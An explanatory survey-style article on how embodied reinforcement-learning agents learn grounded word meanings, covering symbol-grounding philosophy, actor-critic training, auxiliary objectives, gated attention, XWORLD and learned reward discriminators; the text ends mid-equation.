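# How embodied reinforcement-learning agents learn what words mean, and whether they can do so without language supervision

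## What it means for an agent's words to be grounded

Embodied language learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a system can learn what words mean while it perceives a world and acts in it. The system, called an embodied agent, may be a robot in a kitchen or a program that controls a body in simulated rooms. Researchers often train such agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent tries actions, receives reward when they go well, and gradually comes to favor the actions that earned more. A word is grounded for an agent when the agent has connected the word to the perceptions or actions it refers to and can use that connection when it acts.

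*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained at DeepMind in episodes much like this one. The agent stands in a room, equally far from a striped ladder and a plain one. It receives the text "pick the striped ladder" and a stream of images of whatever is in front of it. It has no built-in knowledge of what "striped" or "ladder" means, or even that the text matters. It gets a reward of 1 if it walks to the striped ladder and selects it, and −1 if it selects the plain one. If it hasn't chosen after 300 steps, the episode ends. The next episode has a new room, new objects and a new instruction. This example combines the scoring from the paper's simplest task, which used one-word instructions, with a phrase from a later task.

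Suppose that after many episodes the agent nearly always picks correctly. Whether it has learned what "striped ladder" means depends on what counts as knowing a meaning, which people were debating before such agents existed.

### Symbols, dictionaries and rabbits

The classic program for obeying instructions about a world is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT and described in 1972. Its world held virtual blocks, cones and balls, and a user could type "Pick up a big red block" and watch the program do it. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), SHRDLU used parsing rules for the sentence, inference rules for facts such as where a block is after a move, and action rules for changing the world. It also used axioms, such as that no two blocks can be in the same place, to rule out impossible readings. Winograd had fixed the link between "red" and the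 red blocks by hand. A user could define a name for an arrangement of blocks using words the program already had, but SHRDLU could not learn from experience what a word such as "red" refers to.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad explained why the symbols in a purely symbolic program seem to have no meaning of their own. The program manipulates tokens by explicit rules that respond only to the tokens' shapes. People can read the tokens as being about horses or chess moves, but that meaning comes from the people. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. Someone who already had a first language and knew the world might conceivably manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language could only go from one meaningless symbol to another, and Harnad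 thought a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

His proposed solution starts with the senses. Internal copies of sensory input, which he called iconic representations, let a system judge how alike two horses look. Feature detectors, which he called categorical representations, keep only the features that distinguish horses from animals they might be confused with, such as mules and donkeys. The name "horse" attaches to the detector's output. Once some words are grounded this way, a learner can acquire others through verbal descriptions alone. A learner who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. "Striped ladder" combines grounded words in the same way, so an agent that has learned "striped" from chairs and "ladder" from plain ladders has, in principle, all it needs to understand the phrase.

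Harnad's problem concerns learners who have words but no contact with the world. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), raised a difficulty that remains even for learners who have both. A linguist among people whose language is unknown to her sees a rabbit run past and hears "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief temporal stage of a rabbit, and pointing at any of these is pointing at the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine concluded there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right, which is a stronger claim than that the right one is hard to find.

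An engineer who takes no position on that still faces the practical half of the problem. If every striped thing in training is a ladder, the agent can take "striped" to mean "ladder" and still collect full reward. More varied rooms fix this. For the instruction to pick a pink striped ladder, Hermann and colleagues describe a world that also contains an entirely pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, so that no single word is enough to find the target. Variety can't remove every ambiguity, however. An agent that walks up to a ladder has also walked up to the ladder's rungs, and no reward for fetching can separate the two readings. It is not clear that this is a defect in an agent that only fetches. It would start to matter if someone asked the agent to count ladders, although Quine would answer that one can reinterpret the counting words to fit.

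### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step the agent receives an observation, here an image, and takes an action, such as a step or a turn. It then receives a reward, which at most steps is zero. The rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action is its policy, written π. For an agent that takes instructions the policy has the form

π(a | observation, instruction),

which is the probability of each action a, given what the agent sees and the sentence it has received. In practice π is a neural network, usually with some memory of earlier observations, because one image seldom shows the whole room.

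Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected return,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over many episodes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37, so quick success beats slow success.

Ignoring the discount, a policy that never errs in the room with two ladders earns 1 per episode. A policy that ignores the sentence, however well it sees, picks the right ladder half the time and averages 0, provided that the designers draw objects and instructions at random. This difference in reward is the only incentive to learn words. In a room that always contains just one object worth picking, the difference is zero because a policy can ignore the text and still collect the full reward, so RL does not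 correct it.

### Three senses of "grounded"

Someone who says that an agent has grounded "ladder" may mean that the agent behaves correctly when it receives the word, that something inside the agent tracks ladders, or that this internal state causes the agent to go to the ladder. These claims are easy to confuse, and different experiments are needed to test them.

Correct behaviour is the easiest sign of grounding to measure and to over-interpret. In their survey *Embodied Language Learning*, Amin and Rayz (2024) observe that most work assesses grounding only implicitly, through task scores, and that models can do well by picking up accidental patterns in the training data. A score also depends on the whole system, so it can change when the handling of language doesn't. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the robot model CogACT, whose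 success rate changed substantially when its developers changed the component that generates motion and left the vision-language part alone. Better behavioural evidence comes from keeping the room fixed and changing only the sentence. Such tests include wrong objects whose descriptions share some words with the target's, and use rooms and phrases the agent has not met.

To show that an internal representation tracks the referent, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as the ladder's position, from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the information is connected to the word, since any decent vision network will respond differently to ladders and chairs without any language training. In a more telling test, researchers give the network the same image with two different instructions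 and check whether its activity shifts to represent whichever object the instruction names.

Some robots represent the state of the world in plain language, which makes the representation easy to read but no more likely to be true. Guo and colleagues point to Statler, which keeps a written record of that state and may update it based on the action the robot attempted, without separately observing whether the action worked.

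To test whether a system uses a representation causally, researchers change the representation, leave the rest of the system as it was, and see whether the output changes. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports behavioural, internal and causal evidence separately, for models that predict words instead of moving a body. It measures prediction by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word, so lower is better. Surprisal was lower when the item matching the word was present in the scene. Wu and colleagues also found two kinds of attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the input) with strong links to that item. "Gather" heads collect earlier context at the item's position, and "aggregate" heads carry information from there to the position where the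 model predicts the word.

When they then switched off the aggregate heads, surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76, and switching off the gather heads lowered it slightly, to 4.69. Someone who had looked only at where the attention went might well have concluded that the aggregate and gather heads both mattered.

Wu and colleagues think the intervention brings their result close to Harnad, who required a causal link between a symbol and its referent. This is partly right. Harnad's link runs from the object, through the senses, to the representation, whereas switching off a head tests the link from representation to output. The "scene" in their main experiment was also a written description, though a further experiment with real images found the same pattern for aggregate heads. An embodied agent needs the whole chain, from ladder to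 image to representation to walking.

Guo and colleagues audited 105 papers on language in embodied agents. In 97, the experimenters intervened on the language-derived component and reported a change in behaviour, and 85 had a matched comparison against the main rival explanation. Only 30 showed an observed outcome leading to a revision that changed a later attempt. Guo and colleagues chose papers whose mechanisms they could trace, so these figures are not rates for the field, and each comparison supports only the claim it was designed to test.

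Philosophers also disagree about whether grounding requires a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of the word (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that the central one is referential grounding, which concerns whether an internal state is about something in the world. On their account, embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and some language models that have received only text may have it, particularly after training on human feedback. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that such models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they work on text whose words people had already grounded through experience.

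Whoever is right about this, an agent that has to fetch a ladder needs the sensorimotor connection. But "not sufficient" is a fair warning to roboticists, since a camera and a gripper do not by themselves make a system's words refer to anything. The point about inherited text also affects how one counts supervision, because a robot built on a pretrained language model starts with a great deal that came from text people wrote.

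### Grades of language supervision

Researchers use the word "unsupervised" loosely. Hermann and colleagues describe their agent as combining reinforcement and unsupervised learning, yet one of the "unsupervised" parts trained the network to predict the instruction's words from the image, which is close to captioning. A more useful test is whether a person or program needed the correct meaning of a word to produce the training signal. If so, the signal is explicit language supervision, and methods differ in how much of it they use.

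Word labels and word-prediction targets give the most help. Harnad's own proposal relies on this kind of help, because his network was to learn from sensory icons paired with feedback about their names. One of the two main approaches that Amin and Rayz find in robotics also relies on it, since the robot receives descriptions of objects or of its own actions while it handles the objects.

The other approach is instruction following, with a reward that depends on the instruction. The program that computes the reward must already contain the information about which object is the striped ladder, because picking that ladder in the same room gives a reward of 1 under one instruction and −1 under another. This is true even though the approach looks different, since nobody supplies a definition and the agent has to find everything out by moving around.

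In a room with two objects, a single reward identifies the correct object, because 1 means the one the agent reached and −1 means the other. With ten objects, a −1 rules out only one candidate, and the agent gets no information until it reaches something. So the reward is less informative than a label and arrives later, but it comes from the same source. Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* when they write that instruction following prescribes language learning.

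Training a model to predict a mixed stream of words and observations provides less language supervision. Wu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token in transcripts of children and their parents, in which notes about the scene run alongside the speech. "Book" in a scene note and "book" in speech were separate tokens, with nothing in their encoding to relate them, and no one marked which word went with which thing. Still, the prediction targets included words, and those words often appeared near notes about the things they referred to, because parents tend to talk about what is in front of the child.

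Text may also help with a task that does not require it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the agent has to reach a blue office in a building whose layout changes from task to task, and a sign describes where the office is. The agent earns nothing for looking at the sign and can search every room instead. The reward would be computed the same way if the sign were blank, so computing it does not require reading. The only remaining supervision is that the designers made the sign reliably match the building.

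At the far end, nothing pairs words with the world. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) examines whether a world model, a network that learns to predict its surroundings, forms organised representations of direction and position when its training consists only of random physical exploration, without words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that numerical codes learned separately from text, images, sound and neural signals develop a similar structure without explicit pairings, which suggests that words might be matched to percepts by structure alone. Neither is enough to give an agent grounded words, since the exploring model has no words and a pair of aligned codes does not act. Agents that form concepts first and learn names for them afterwards fall between grades, because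 they need no language to form the concepts but usually need some to learn the names.

The open question is how far down this scale training can go and still produce an agent whose words affect its behaviour through representations of the things they refer to, including in rooms and with phrases it has not met before. Quine's problem is harder at the unpaired end, where the learner has no examples that pair words with experience. It can only match the overall pattern of its words to the overall pattern of its experience, and more than one match may fit.

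## Learning words from rewards for following instructions

In 2017, research groups at DeepMind, Baidu and Carnegie Mellon University each trained agents that started from random network weights and learned words largely from rewards for following instructions. Researchers have since turned to agents built on pretrained models, but the older agents are still useful to study because they had no earlier training that could have taught them words. The DeepMind agent, which Hermann and colleagues trained to pick striped ladders, learned nothing in its first form. Its designers then made additions that affect how much language supervision we should say it had.

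### From an image and a sentence to an action

The agent's network had four modules, and training adjusted all of them together. The vision module was a convolutional network that received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The module's three layers produced 64 maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 positions, or 3,136 numbers in all. One map might come to respond to stripes and another to red without anyone assigning these roles.

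The language module turned each word into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts. For most tasks it added up the embeddings of the words in the instruction. This made training faster but lost word order, so "pick the red object next to the green object" would have the same sum as the sentence with the colours swapped. Where order mattered, Hermann and colleagues instead used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words one at a time and keeps a running memory of them.

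The mixing module only joined the 3,136 numbers from the image and the 128 from the sentence into one list. The action module, another LSTM, combined this list with its own memory of earlier steps. It output the policy π and the value V, an estimate of how much discounted reward the agent would collect from that point on.

### What one reward does to the network

Hermann and colleagues trained the network with advantage actor-critic, an algorithm from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It takes R_t, the discounted return counted from step t onwards, and moves the network's weights, written θ, in the direction

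∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t; θ) × (R_t − V(s_t)).

Here a_t is the action that the agent took at step t, and s_t is the instruction together with the agent's observations so far. The gradient ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t; θ) is the direction in which changing the weights most quickly makes the same action more probable in the same situation. The advantage, R_t − V(s_t), measures how much better the outcome was than the agent predicted. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting V(s_t) makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

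In Mnih and colleagues' version, the algorithm updates after a limited number of steps instead of waiting for the end of a long episode, and uses V to estimate the rewards still to come. An added term favours policies with high entropy, which spread their probability over many actions, so that the agent doesn't settle on a poor policy early. Many copies of the agent also run at once in separate copies of the world (Hermann and colleagues ran 32), because successive moments in one room are too alike to learn from efficiently.

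In the room with the striped and the plain ladder, an untrained agent, whose V is near 0, might be told to pick the striped one and reach it by chance after 60 steps. With γ at 0.99, the return at the start of the walk is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and the update makes every action along the way slightly more probable, even irrelevant ones such as looking at the wall. If the instruction had been to pick the plain ladder, the same walk would have returned −0.55, and the update would have made the same actions less probable. Because the instructions are random, these opposite updates cancel over many episodes for any weight that affects walking in general. They add up only for weights through which the word changes how the agent responds to the image, which are the weights that must change for the agent to learn the word.

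The arithmetic of the reward makes the start especially slow. Let q be the probability that the agent reaches either object before its 300 steps run out, and p the probability that the object it reaches is the right one. Leaving out the discount, its average reward is

q × p × 1 + q × (1 − p) × (−1) = q(2p − 1).

For an agent that ignores the word, p is ½ and the average reward is 0, whether it always picks an object or stands still. So until the agent knows something about words, reaching objects more often doesn't raise its average reward, and until it reaches objects fairly often, it has little chance to learn words. If it reaches an object in one episode out of ten, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 per episode. If it always reaches one, the same improvement adds 0.2. Hermann and colleagues balanced the rewards where they could so that a random agent would average 0, because otherwise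 an agent might do well without grounding the text, but this balancing also makes learning slow to start.

Each episode can last up to 300 steps but also provides at most one bit of information about what the word means. Once the agent is right nine times out of ten, the outcome is mostly predictable and provides only about 0.47 bits.

Language models also get little information from a reward that only marks an answer as pass or fail. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that such sparse rewards make it hard to analyse how training improves a model's answers. Training can still work with so few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that predicting text supplies far more bits than a reward does, but most of them are about things the model doesn't need to know, while the reward's single bit is entirely about the task.

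The DeepMind agent had to learn to see and walk from the same rewards that taught it words, and a rough count suggests that learning the words was not the main difficulty. Its first experiment used 59 words. A learner that could already walk and recognise all 59 properties would only have to find out which word went with which property. There are 59! possible pairings, and choosing one takes log₂(59!), or about 266 bits. At no more than one bit per episode, that requires at least 266 episodes. A real learner would need more, but hardly millions more.

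### Giving the agent more to predict

In that experiment, each instruction was a single word for a shape, colour, surface pattern, relative size or relative shade. Hermann and colleagues trained 16 copies of each version of the agent, with settings such as the learning rate drawn at random, and plotted the best five. The agent showed no learning with reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned fastest with four auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks that train parts of the same network alongside the reward.

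Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced two of these auxiliary tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, because they were concerned that an agent that seldom gets a reward is slow to learn what a rewarding situation looks like. In reward prediction, the network looks at a few recent frames from a stored episode and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The training samples are chosen so that half of them end in a reward, however rare rewards are. This doesn't distort the agent's behaviour, because the predictor is used only to improve the visual features. In value replay, the network practises estimating V on stored experience. On a set of 3D maze tasks, an agent that trained on both, and also practised changing the pixels in parts of its view, learned ten times faster on average than a plain actor-critic agent. It reached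 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the plain agent.

Hermann and colleagues added two objectives of their own. In temporal autoencoding, which uses no words, the network takes the current image and the agent's chosen action and predicts the next image. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. If the agent turns left, objects in view should shift right, so a network that predicts well has to represent objects and how movement affects them.

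In language prediction, the network predicts the word in the instruction from the current image. If the agent is facing a ladder and the instruction is "ladder", the loss is −log P("ladder" | image). The output layer reuses the embeddings from the language module, so training pulls the embedding of "ladder" towards the visual features of ladders. The agent can learn this connection by looking around, without reaching an object.

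Added together, the losses are

L = L_A3C + λ₁L_RP + λ₂L_VR + λ₃L_tAE + λ₄L_LP,

where L_A3C is the actor-critic loss, the other terms belong to reward prediction, value replay, temporal autoencoding and language prediction, and each λ is a weight between 0.1 and 1.

Of the training objectives, only language prediction comes close to captioning, although Hermann and colleagues call it unsupervised. The captions are unreliable, because an agent given the instruction "ladder" may be looking at a chair. Over many episodes, the word still appears more often when the agent is facing a ladder than when it is facing a chair. The objective also provides a training signal at every step instead of once per episode.

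The published curves show that all four objectives together were enough in this setup and that reward alone was not, but they are a poor guide to how much each objective contributed. Removing one objective shows what it adds to the others, which may differ from what it would do alone, and dividing the credit properly would require testing all 16 combinations. Some settings, including the λ weights, were drawn at random, and the curves plot only the best five of 16 runs, so they show what a version can do with good settings but not how often it works. The horizontal axis counts episodes, although an agent with four extra tasks does more computing in each. Even if a curve rises sooner with language prediction, it doesn't show whether the word targets taught the agent meanings or just trained its vision faster.

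Reward alone does not always fail. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), a very similar DeepMind agent learned 56 words with plain actor-critic training. Reward prediction made learning faster but wasn't necessary. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and the two objects always stood in the same two places at the front of the room, so the agent could reach one of them with a simple habit of movement. That would raise q early, which may be why the deadlock broke, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

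### Why later words come faster

Hermann and colleagues also measured how much of the training time went into learning words at all. They taught 20 shape words, including "banana", "cow" and "saxophone", to three agents. One started from scratch, one had already learned "ball" and "tv", and one had already learned 20 other shape words. Training on the earlier words stopped once the agent averaged 9.5 out of 10 over 1,000 episodes. Because a wrong pick scores −10, that average means the agent was right about 97.5% of the time.

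The agent that knew two words learned the new ones notably faster than the agent that started from scratch. Knowing two words can hardly have helped it learn "saxophone", so most of the benefit must have come from knowing how to look and move, and that objects differ from walls. The agent that knew 20 words was faster still. Hermann and colleagues conclude that knowing some words helps an agent learn more. That may be true, but this agent had also learned to tell apart 20 shapes instead of two, so it was probably better at recognising shapes, which could explain its faster learning instead. A control agent trained on the same 20 shapes in a task without words would help separate the two explanations.

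Hill and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got the same ordering. Their agent learned almost nothing for a while and then picked up words at an accelerating rate, as young children do during the "vocabulary spurt". Given the formula q(2p − 1), we would expect something like this even if the way the agent handles words didn't change, because getting better at reaching objects increases the reward for knowing words, and knowing more words increases the reward for reaching objects.

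For harder tasks the agent needed a curriculum, a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. Hermann and colleagues needed four lessons to teach it to fetch an object from a room identified by the colour of its floor, each with a more complex layout or a wider choice of objects and words. Only an agent that had solved one lesson could solve the next. They used a two-step curriculum to train a single agent on three kinds of instruction: picking objects of a given colour, picking an object next to another one, and picking an object in a particular room. The agent could not tell from the image which kind of task it faced, so it had to use the instruction.

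Hill and colleagues applied the idea to vocabulary. Their agent started with two shape words and moved on to five, ten and finally 40, each time after averaging 9.8 out of 10 over 1,000 trials. It learned all 40 sooner than an agent trained on all of them from the start. One likely reason is that each word comes up more often in a smaller set, in every other episode with two words compared with one in 40 with the full set. The researchers chose the early words at random, so the benefit didn't depend on picking easy words first.

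### What the agent takes an ambiguous word to mean

Different interpretations of a word can earn an agent the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one it learns. Hill and colleagues used an experiment from developmental psychology to test which interpretation their agent favoured. Young children who hear a new word for an unfamiliar object tend to assume that it refers to the object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture, a tendency called the shape bias.

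During training, the invented word "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils and no other black objects. "Dax" could therefore mean "pencil", "black" or "black pencil", and the agent would have earned full reward with any of these meanings. In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

The agent's choice depended on what other words it had learned. An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, and so did an agent that had learned eight of each. Only an agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is the quicker route to reward when the vocabulary is balanced, because colour is directly present in the pixel values, whereas the network has to construct shape from them.

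*Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the study, relates this to children, whose surroundings contain many more shape words than colour words. It favours the view that the human shape bias comes from this experience and not from the default state of human perception. The simulation shows that experience can be enough to produce such a bias in one kind of network. It is weaker evidence about children, because the network's default was colour and a child's may not be. The practical lesson for training agents is better supported. Two agents can score identically on a word and still interpret it differently because of unrelated words in their training.

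Hill and colleagues also modified the network so that the instruction word gave a weight to each position in each of the three layers of the vision module. Colour and shade words drew more on the lower layers, which stay close to the pixels, and shape words drew more on the higher ones. "Left" and "right" involved much less activity from vision than other words did, which they take to mean that the agent grounded these words more in action. This is reasonable, since going to the object on the left takes little knowledge of what the object is. But the measurements show only where activity occurred, so they are not causal evidence. The embeddings of colour words, shape words and the other classes also formed separate clusters, although the network was not given these classes.

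Hill and colleagues list several differences between their agent and a child. The agent receives words as ready-made symbols, so it doesn't have to find them in a stream of speech. It can't use another person's gaze or intentions as clues. It learns from rewards for obeying, which are common for children in some cultures but rare in others. It also needs many episodes to learn each word, whereas a child can learn a new name from a single experience. *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, by Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, describes a later DeepMind agent that narrowed this last gap. The agent had an external memory and was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. After seeing a new object once and being told "This is a dax", it could follow the instruction to put the dax on the bed.

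### Letting the word filter the image

The DeepMind agents laid the word and the image side by side and left later layers to work out how they were related. Those layers have a real problem to solve, because adding the effect of a word to the effect of an image is never enough. Suppose an agent turns left when a score is positive and right when it is negative, and that the score is f(word) + g(image). In image 1 the ladder is on the left and the chair on the right, and in image 2 they have changed places. To obey, the agent needs

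f(ladder) + g(1) > 0 and f(chair) + g(2) > 0,

f(ladder) + g(2) < 0 and f(chair) + g(1) < 0.

The sum of the upper two expressions has to be positive and the sum of the lower two negative. But both sums contain the same four terms, so no choice of f and g will work. The word has to change the image's effect, for example by multiplying it. An LSTM contains multiplications and can do this, but it has to learn the right ones from the reward.

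Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, built the multiplication in. Their network turns the instruction into a vector a with one number between 0 and 1 for each of the 64 maps that come out of the vision module. It then computes

M[i, j, k] = a[i] × x[i, j, k],

where x[i, j, k] is the response of map i at position (j, k). If some map responds to green things, the word "green" can set its number close to 1 and the numbers of the other colour maps close to 0. What reaches the action module is then an image from which the irrelevant features have largely disappeared.

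Chaplot and colleagues tested this in a world built on the video game Doom. The agent received an instruction such as "Go to the short green torch" and had at most 30 steps to reach the right one of five objects. At the easy level, the objects stood in a row in front of the agent. At the medium level, they were scattered but still in view. At the hard level, the agent and the objects started in random places, and the agent might have to turn around to see any of them. The researchers trained one network that combined the instruction and image representations by gating and another that concatenated them. Both used actor-critic training with no auxiliary objectives, and the gated network was slightly smaller.

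| Level | Joined end to end, trained instructions | Gated, trained instructions | Joined end to end, new instructions | Gated, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 80% | 81% |
| Medium | 80% | 89% | 54% | 75% |
| Hard | 24% | 83% | 12% | 73% |

Picking one of five objects at random would succeed 20% of the time. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes, so the ungated network's 24% at the hard level could easily be chance. But at the easy level, the same network succeeded every time on the instructions it had trained on. So concatenating the word and image representations can work when the objects are in view, but it failed when the agent also had to search for them, which is consistent with the trouble Hermann and colleagues had with reward alone.

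Chaplot and colleagues also trained agents by imitation, using a program that knew where everything was and supplied the best action at every step. This gives an agent much more information than a reward does, yet the best imitation agent managed only 36% at the hard level. They explain that reinforcement learning explores and so covers many more situations. But memory confounds the comparison. Their reinforcement-learning agent had an LSTM to remember objects it had turned away from, while their imitation agents had no memory, and memory matters most when the objects start out of view.

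The values in *a* make the gated agent easier to inspect than its predecessors. One number was high for instructions about armour and another for instructions about pillars. No number was high for every instruction that used the generic word "object", which suggests that the network had learned that "object" does not pick out a type. However, the gate applies the same number at every position in a map, so it can select features but not places. If "green torch" lets through both the green map and the torch map, a green pillar and a red torch will each activate one of them, and later layers still have to find the position where both are active.

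### Learning words from questions as well as commands

Baidu's group went further by controlling exactly where language could enter the network. *A Deep Compositional Framework for Human-like Language Acquisition in Virtual Environment* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2017) introduced XWORLD, a flat grid maze that the agent sees from above. A simulated teacher gives a command such as "Please navigate to the apple". The agent earns a positive reward for reaching the target in time and a negative one for hitting a wall or stepping on the wrong object. Each step also carries a small penalty, so standing still gives the agent a negative total, whereas in the DeepMind room it gives zero.

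While the agent moves around, the teacher asks it questions, such as "What is the object in the north?", and supplies the one-word answer. The network minimises the sum of two losses, one for the navigation rewards and one for the answers. The answers are labels, so XWORLD used more explicit language supervision than rewards alone would provide.

The network uses the same embedding of a word to answer questions and to follow commands. To answer a question, it finds the square the question is about, compares the visual features there with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, and answers with the best match. To follow a command, it compares the embedding of a word from the command with the features of every square to map where the named thing is. Both comparisons are essentially a product of the embedding and the features, so if the network learns to answer "watermelon" when asked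 about a square containing a watermelon, it should also be able to find one on command.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, tested this with a vocabulary of 119 object words, 8 colour words, 9 words for spatial relations and 50 grammatical words. Trained on the whole range of sentences, the agent completed 90.5% of navigation commands and answered 99.7% of questions correctly. They then withheld half of the object words from every command and question, so the agent met those words only as answers. It still completed 85.2% of commands that contained them. With 90% of the object words withheld, it completed about 60%.

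This was partly due to the agent's design, which made recognising a thing and finding it the same operation. In the 2017 version, when the two tasks were given separate parameters, success on ordinary commands fell from 89.2% to 6.9%. Training on questions also helped with words that had appeared in commands all along. In the 2018 experiments, an agent trained only on navigation sometimes did nearly as well as one of the better rival designs and sometimes as badly as one of the worst, depending on its random starting weights. Yu and colleagues note that a correct answer is a much stronger training signal than a navigation reward, and the DeepMind agent's need for additional objectives is consistent with this.

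An agent that could answer questions about words could not always act on them. In 2017 Yu and colleagues tested a rival design, the stacked attention network, which answered nearly every question correctly but completed only 10% of its commands. They suggested that its attention was too spread out to guide navigation. In the 2018 experiments, a version of the same design navigated only slightly worse than the team's own, so the earlier failure may have been due as much to details of training as to the design.

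An agent could also follow commands successfully without understanding the words in them. One rival agent did badly when most commands contained words it had met only as answers to questions, but it did surprisingly well on commands to go to the square between two named objects. Yu and colleagues found that it had learned a shortcut. A map usually contained only one pair of objects with a suitable gap between them, so the agent could go to the gap without recognising either object.

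## Where the reward comes from when no program can judge success

The agents that learned words from rewards all acted in simulators that recorded every object's type, colour and position. To reward "pick the red ball", a program only has to look up the object that the agent picked. Most human requests can't be checked this way. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A program would have to accept an L anywhere on the grid, facing any direction, even with stray blue blocks around it, and reject everything else. A program that could do this for any instruction would already be able to interpret the language, which is what the agent is supposed to learn to do.

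When no program can judge success, most methods get the knowledge of what words mean from another source, such as a set of examples, a teacher's descriptions or a pretrained model.

### A judge that learns from examples

Bahdanau and colleagues' method, AGILE, trains two networks together. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator D, which takes an instruction c and an image s of the world and outputs the probability that s satisfies c. The designers supply a fixed set of instructions, each paired with an image of a finished result, but no demonstrations of how to get there. Training then repeats a loop:

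1. The policy receives an instruction and acts.
2. At each step it earns a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary actor-critic update follows.
3. The states that the agent visited go into a buffer, together with the instruction.
4. The discriminator trains to output 1 for pairs from the example set and 0 for pairs from the buffer.

The discriminator's loss is

L_D = E_buffer[−log(1 − D(c, s))] + E_examples[−log D(c, s)].

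Step 4 treats everything the agent does as a failure. This is nearly true at first, but as the agent improves, the buffer fills with successes labelled as failures. An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers from both sources, outputs D = a/(a + b), where a is how often a pair occurs among the examples and b is how often it occurs in the buffer. Suppose the agent reliably puts a red circle above a blue square, but always in the same corner. Then b becomes larger than a for that result, D falls below 0.5, and the agent stops earning reward for a correct arrangement.

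To address this problem, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the sampled buffer states by the discriminator's output and discard the highest, which are the most likely to be real successes. They got the best results by keeping only the lowest 25%. When they kept more, training started faster but performance got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too few is also a problem, because the discarded states include the near misses from which the discriminator could learn most.

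On a 5-by-5 grid with 990 instructions about spatial relations, the AGILE agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent trained with both a programmed reward and the reward-prediction objective reached 99.9%. AGILE learned faster than an agent trained with the programmed reward alone. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's early mistakes helped, because it gave rewards too easily at first and less easily later.

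In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as lines and circles. The researchers wrote no reward program for this task and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. Its success rate was 92% when the grid held only the four blocks it needed and 24% when there were four extra blocks.

The discriminator also remained useful after the environment changed. Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, so the agent had to find new ways to reach the same goals. Its success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further training of the policy, with the discriminator frozen, raised it to 69%.

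AGILE still depends on explicit language supervision, because every example pairs an instruction with a state that satisfies it. The agent needed more than 100,000 examples for its best results on the spatial task, and with 8,000 it reached about 60%. A program generated these examples, so someone still had to write down what the words meant. If nobody could write such a program, people would have to label the images.

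### Storing a failure as a success at something else

Another approach turns the agent's failed episodes into successful examples of other instructions. Suppose the instruction is "get the red key" and the agent picks up a blue ball on its sixth step, which ends the episode with no reward. The agent stores the six steps and the instruction in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience on which it trains. It then stores the same steps again, with the instruction changed to "get the blue ball" and the final reward changed to 1.

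The agent usually learns from this buffer by Q-learning. A network Q(s, a, g) estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s under instruction g. For each stored step, the training target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

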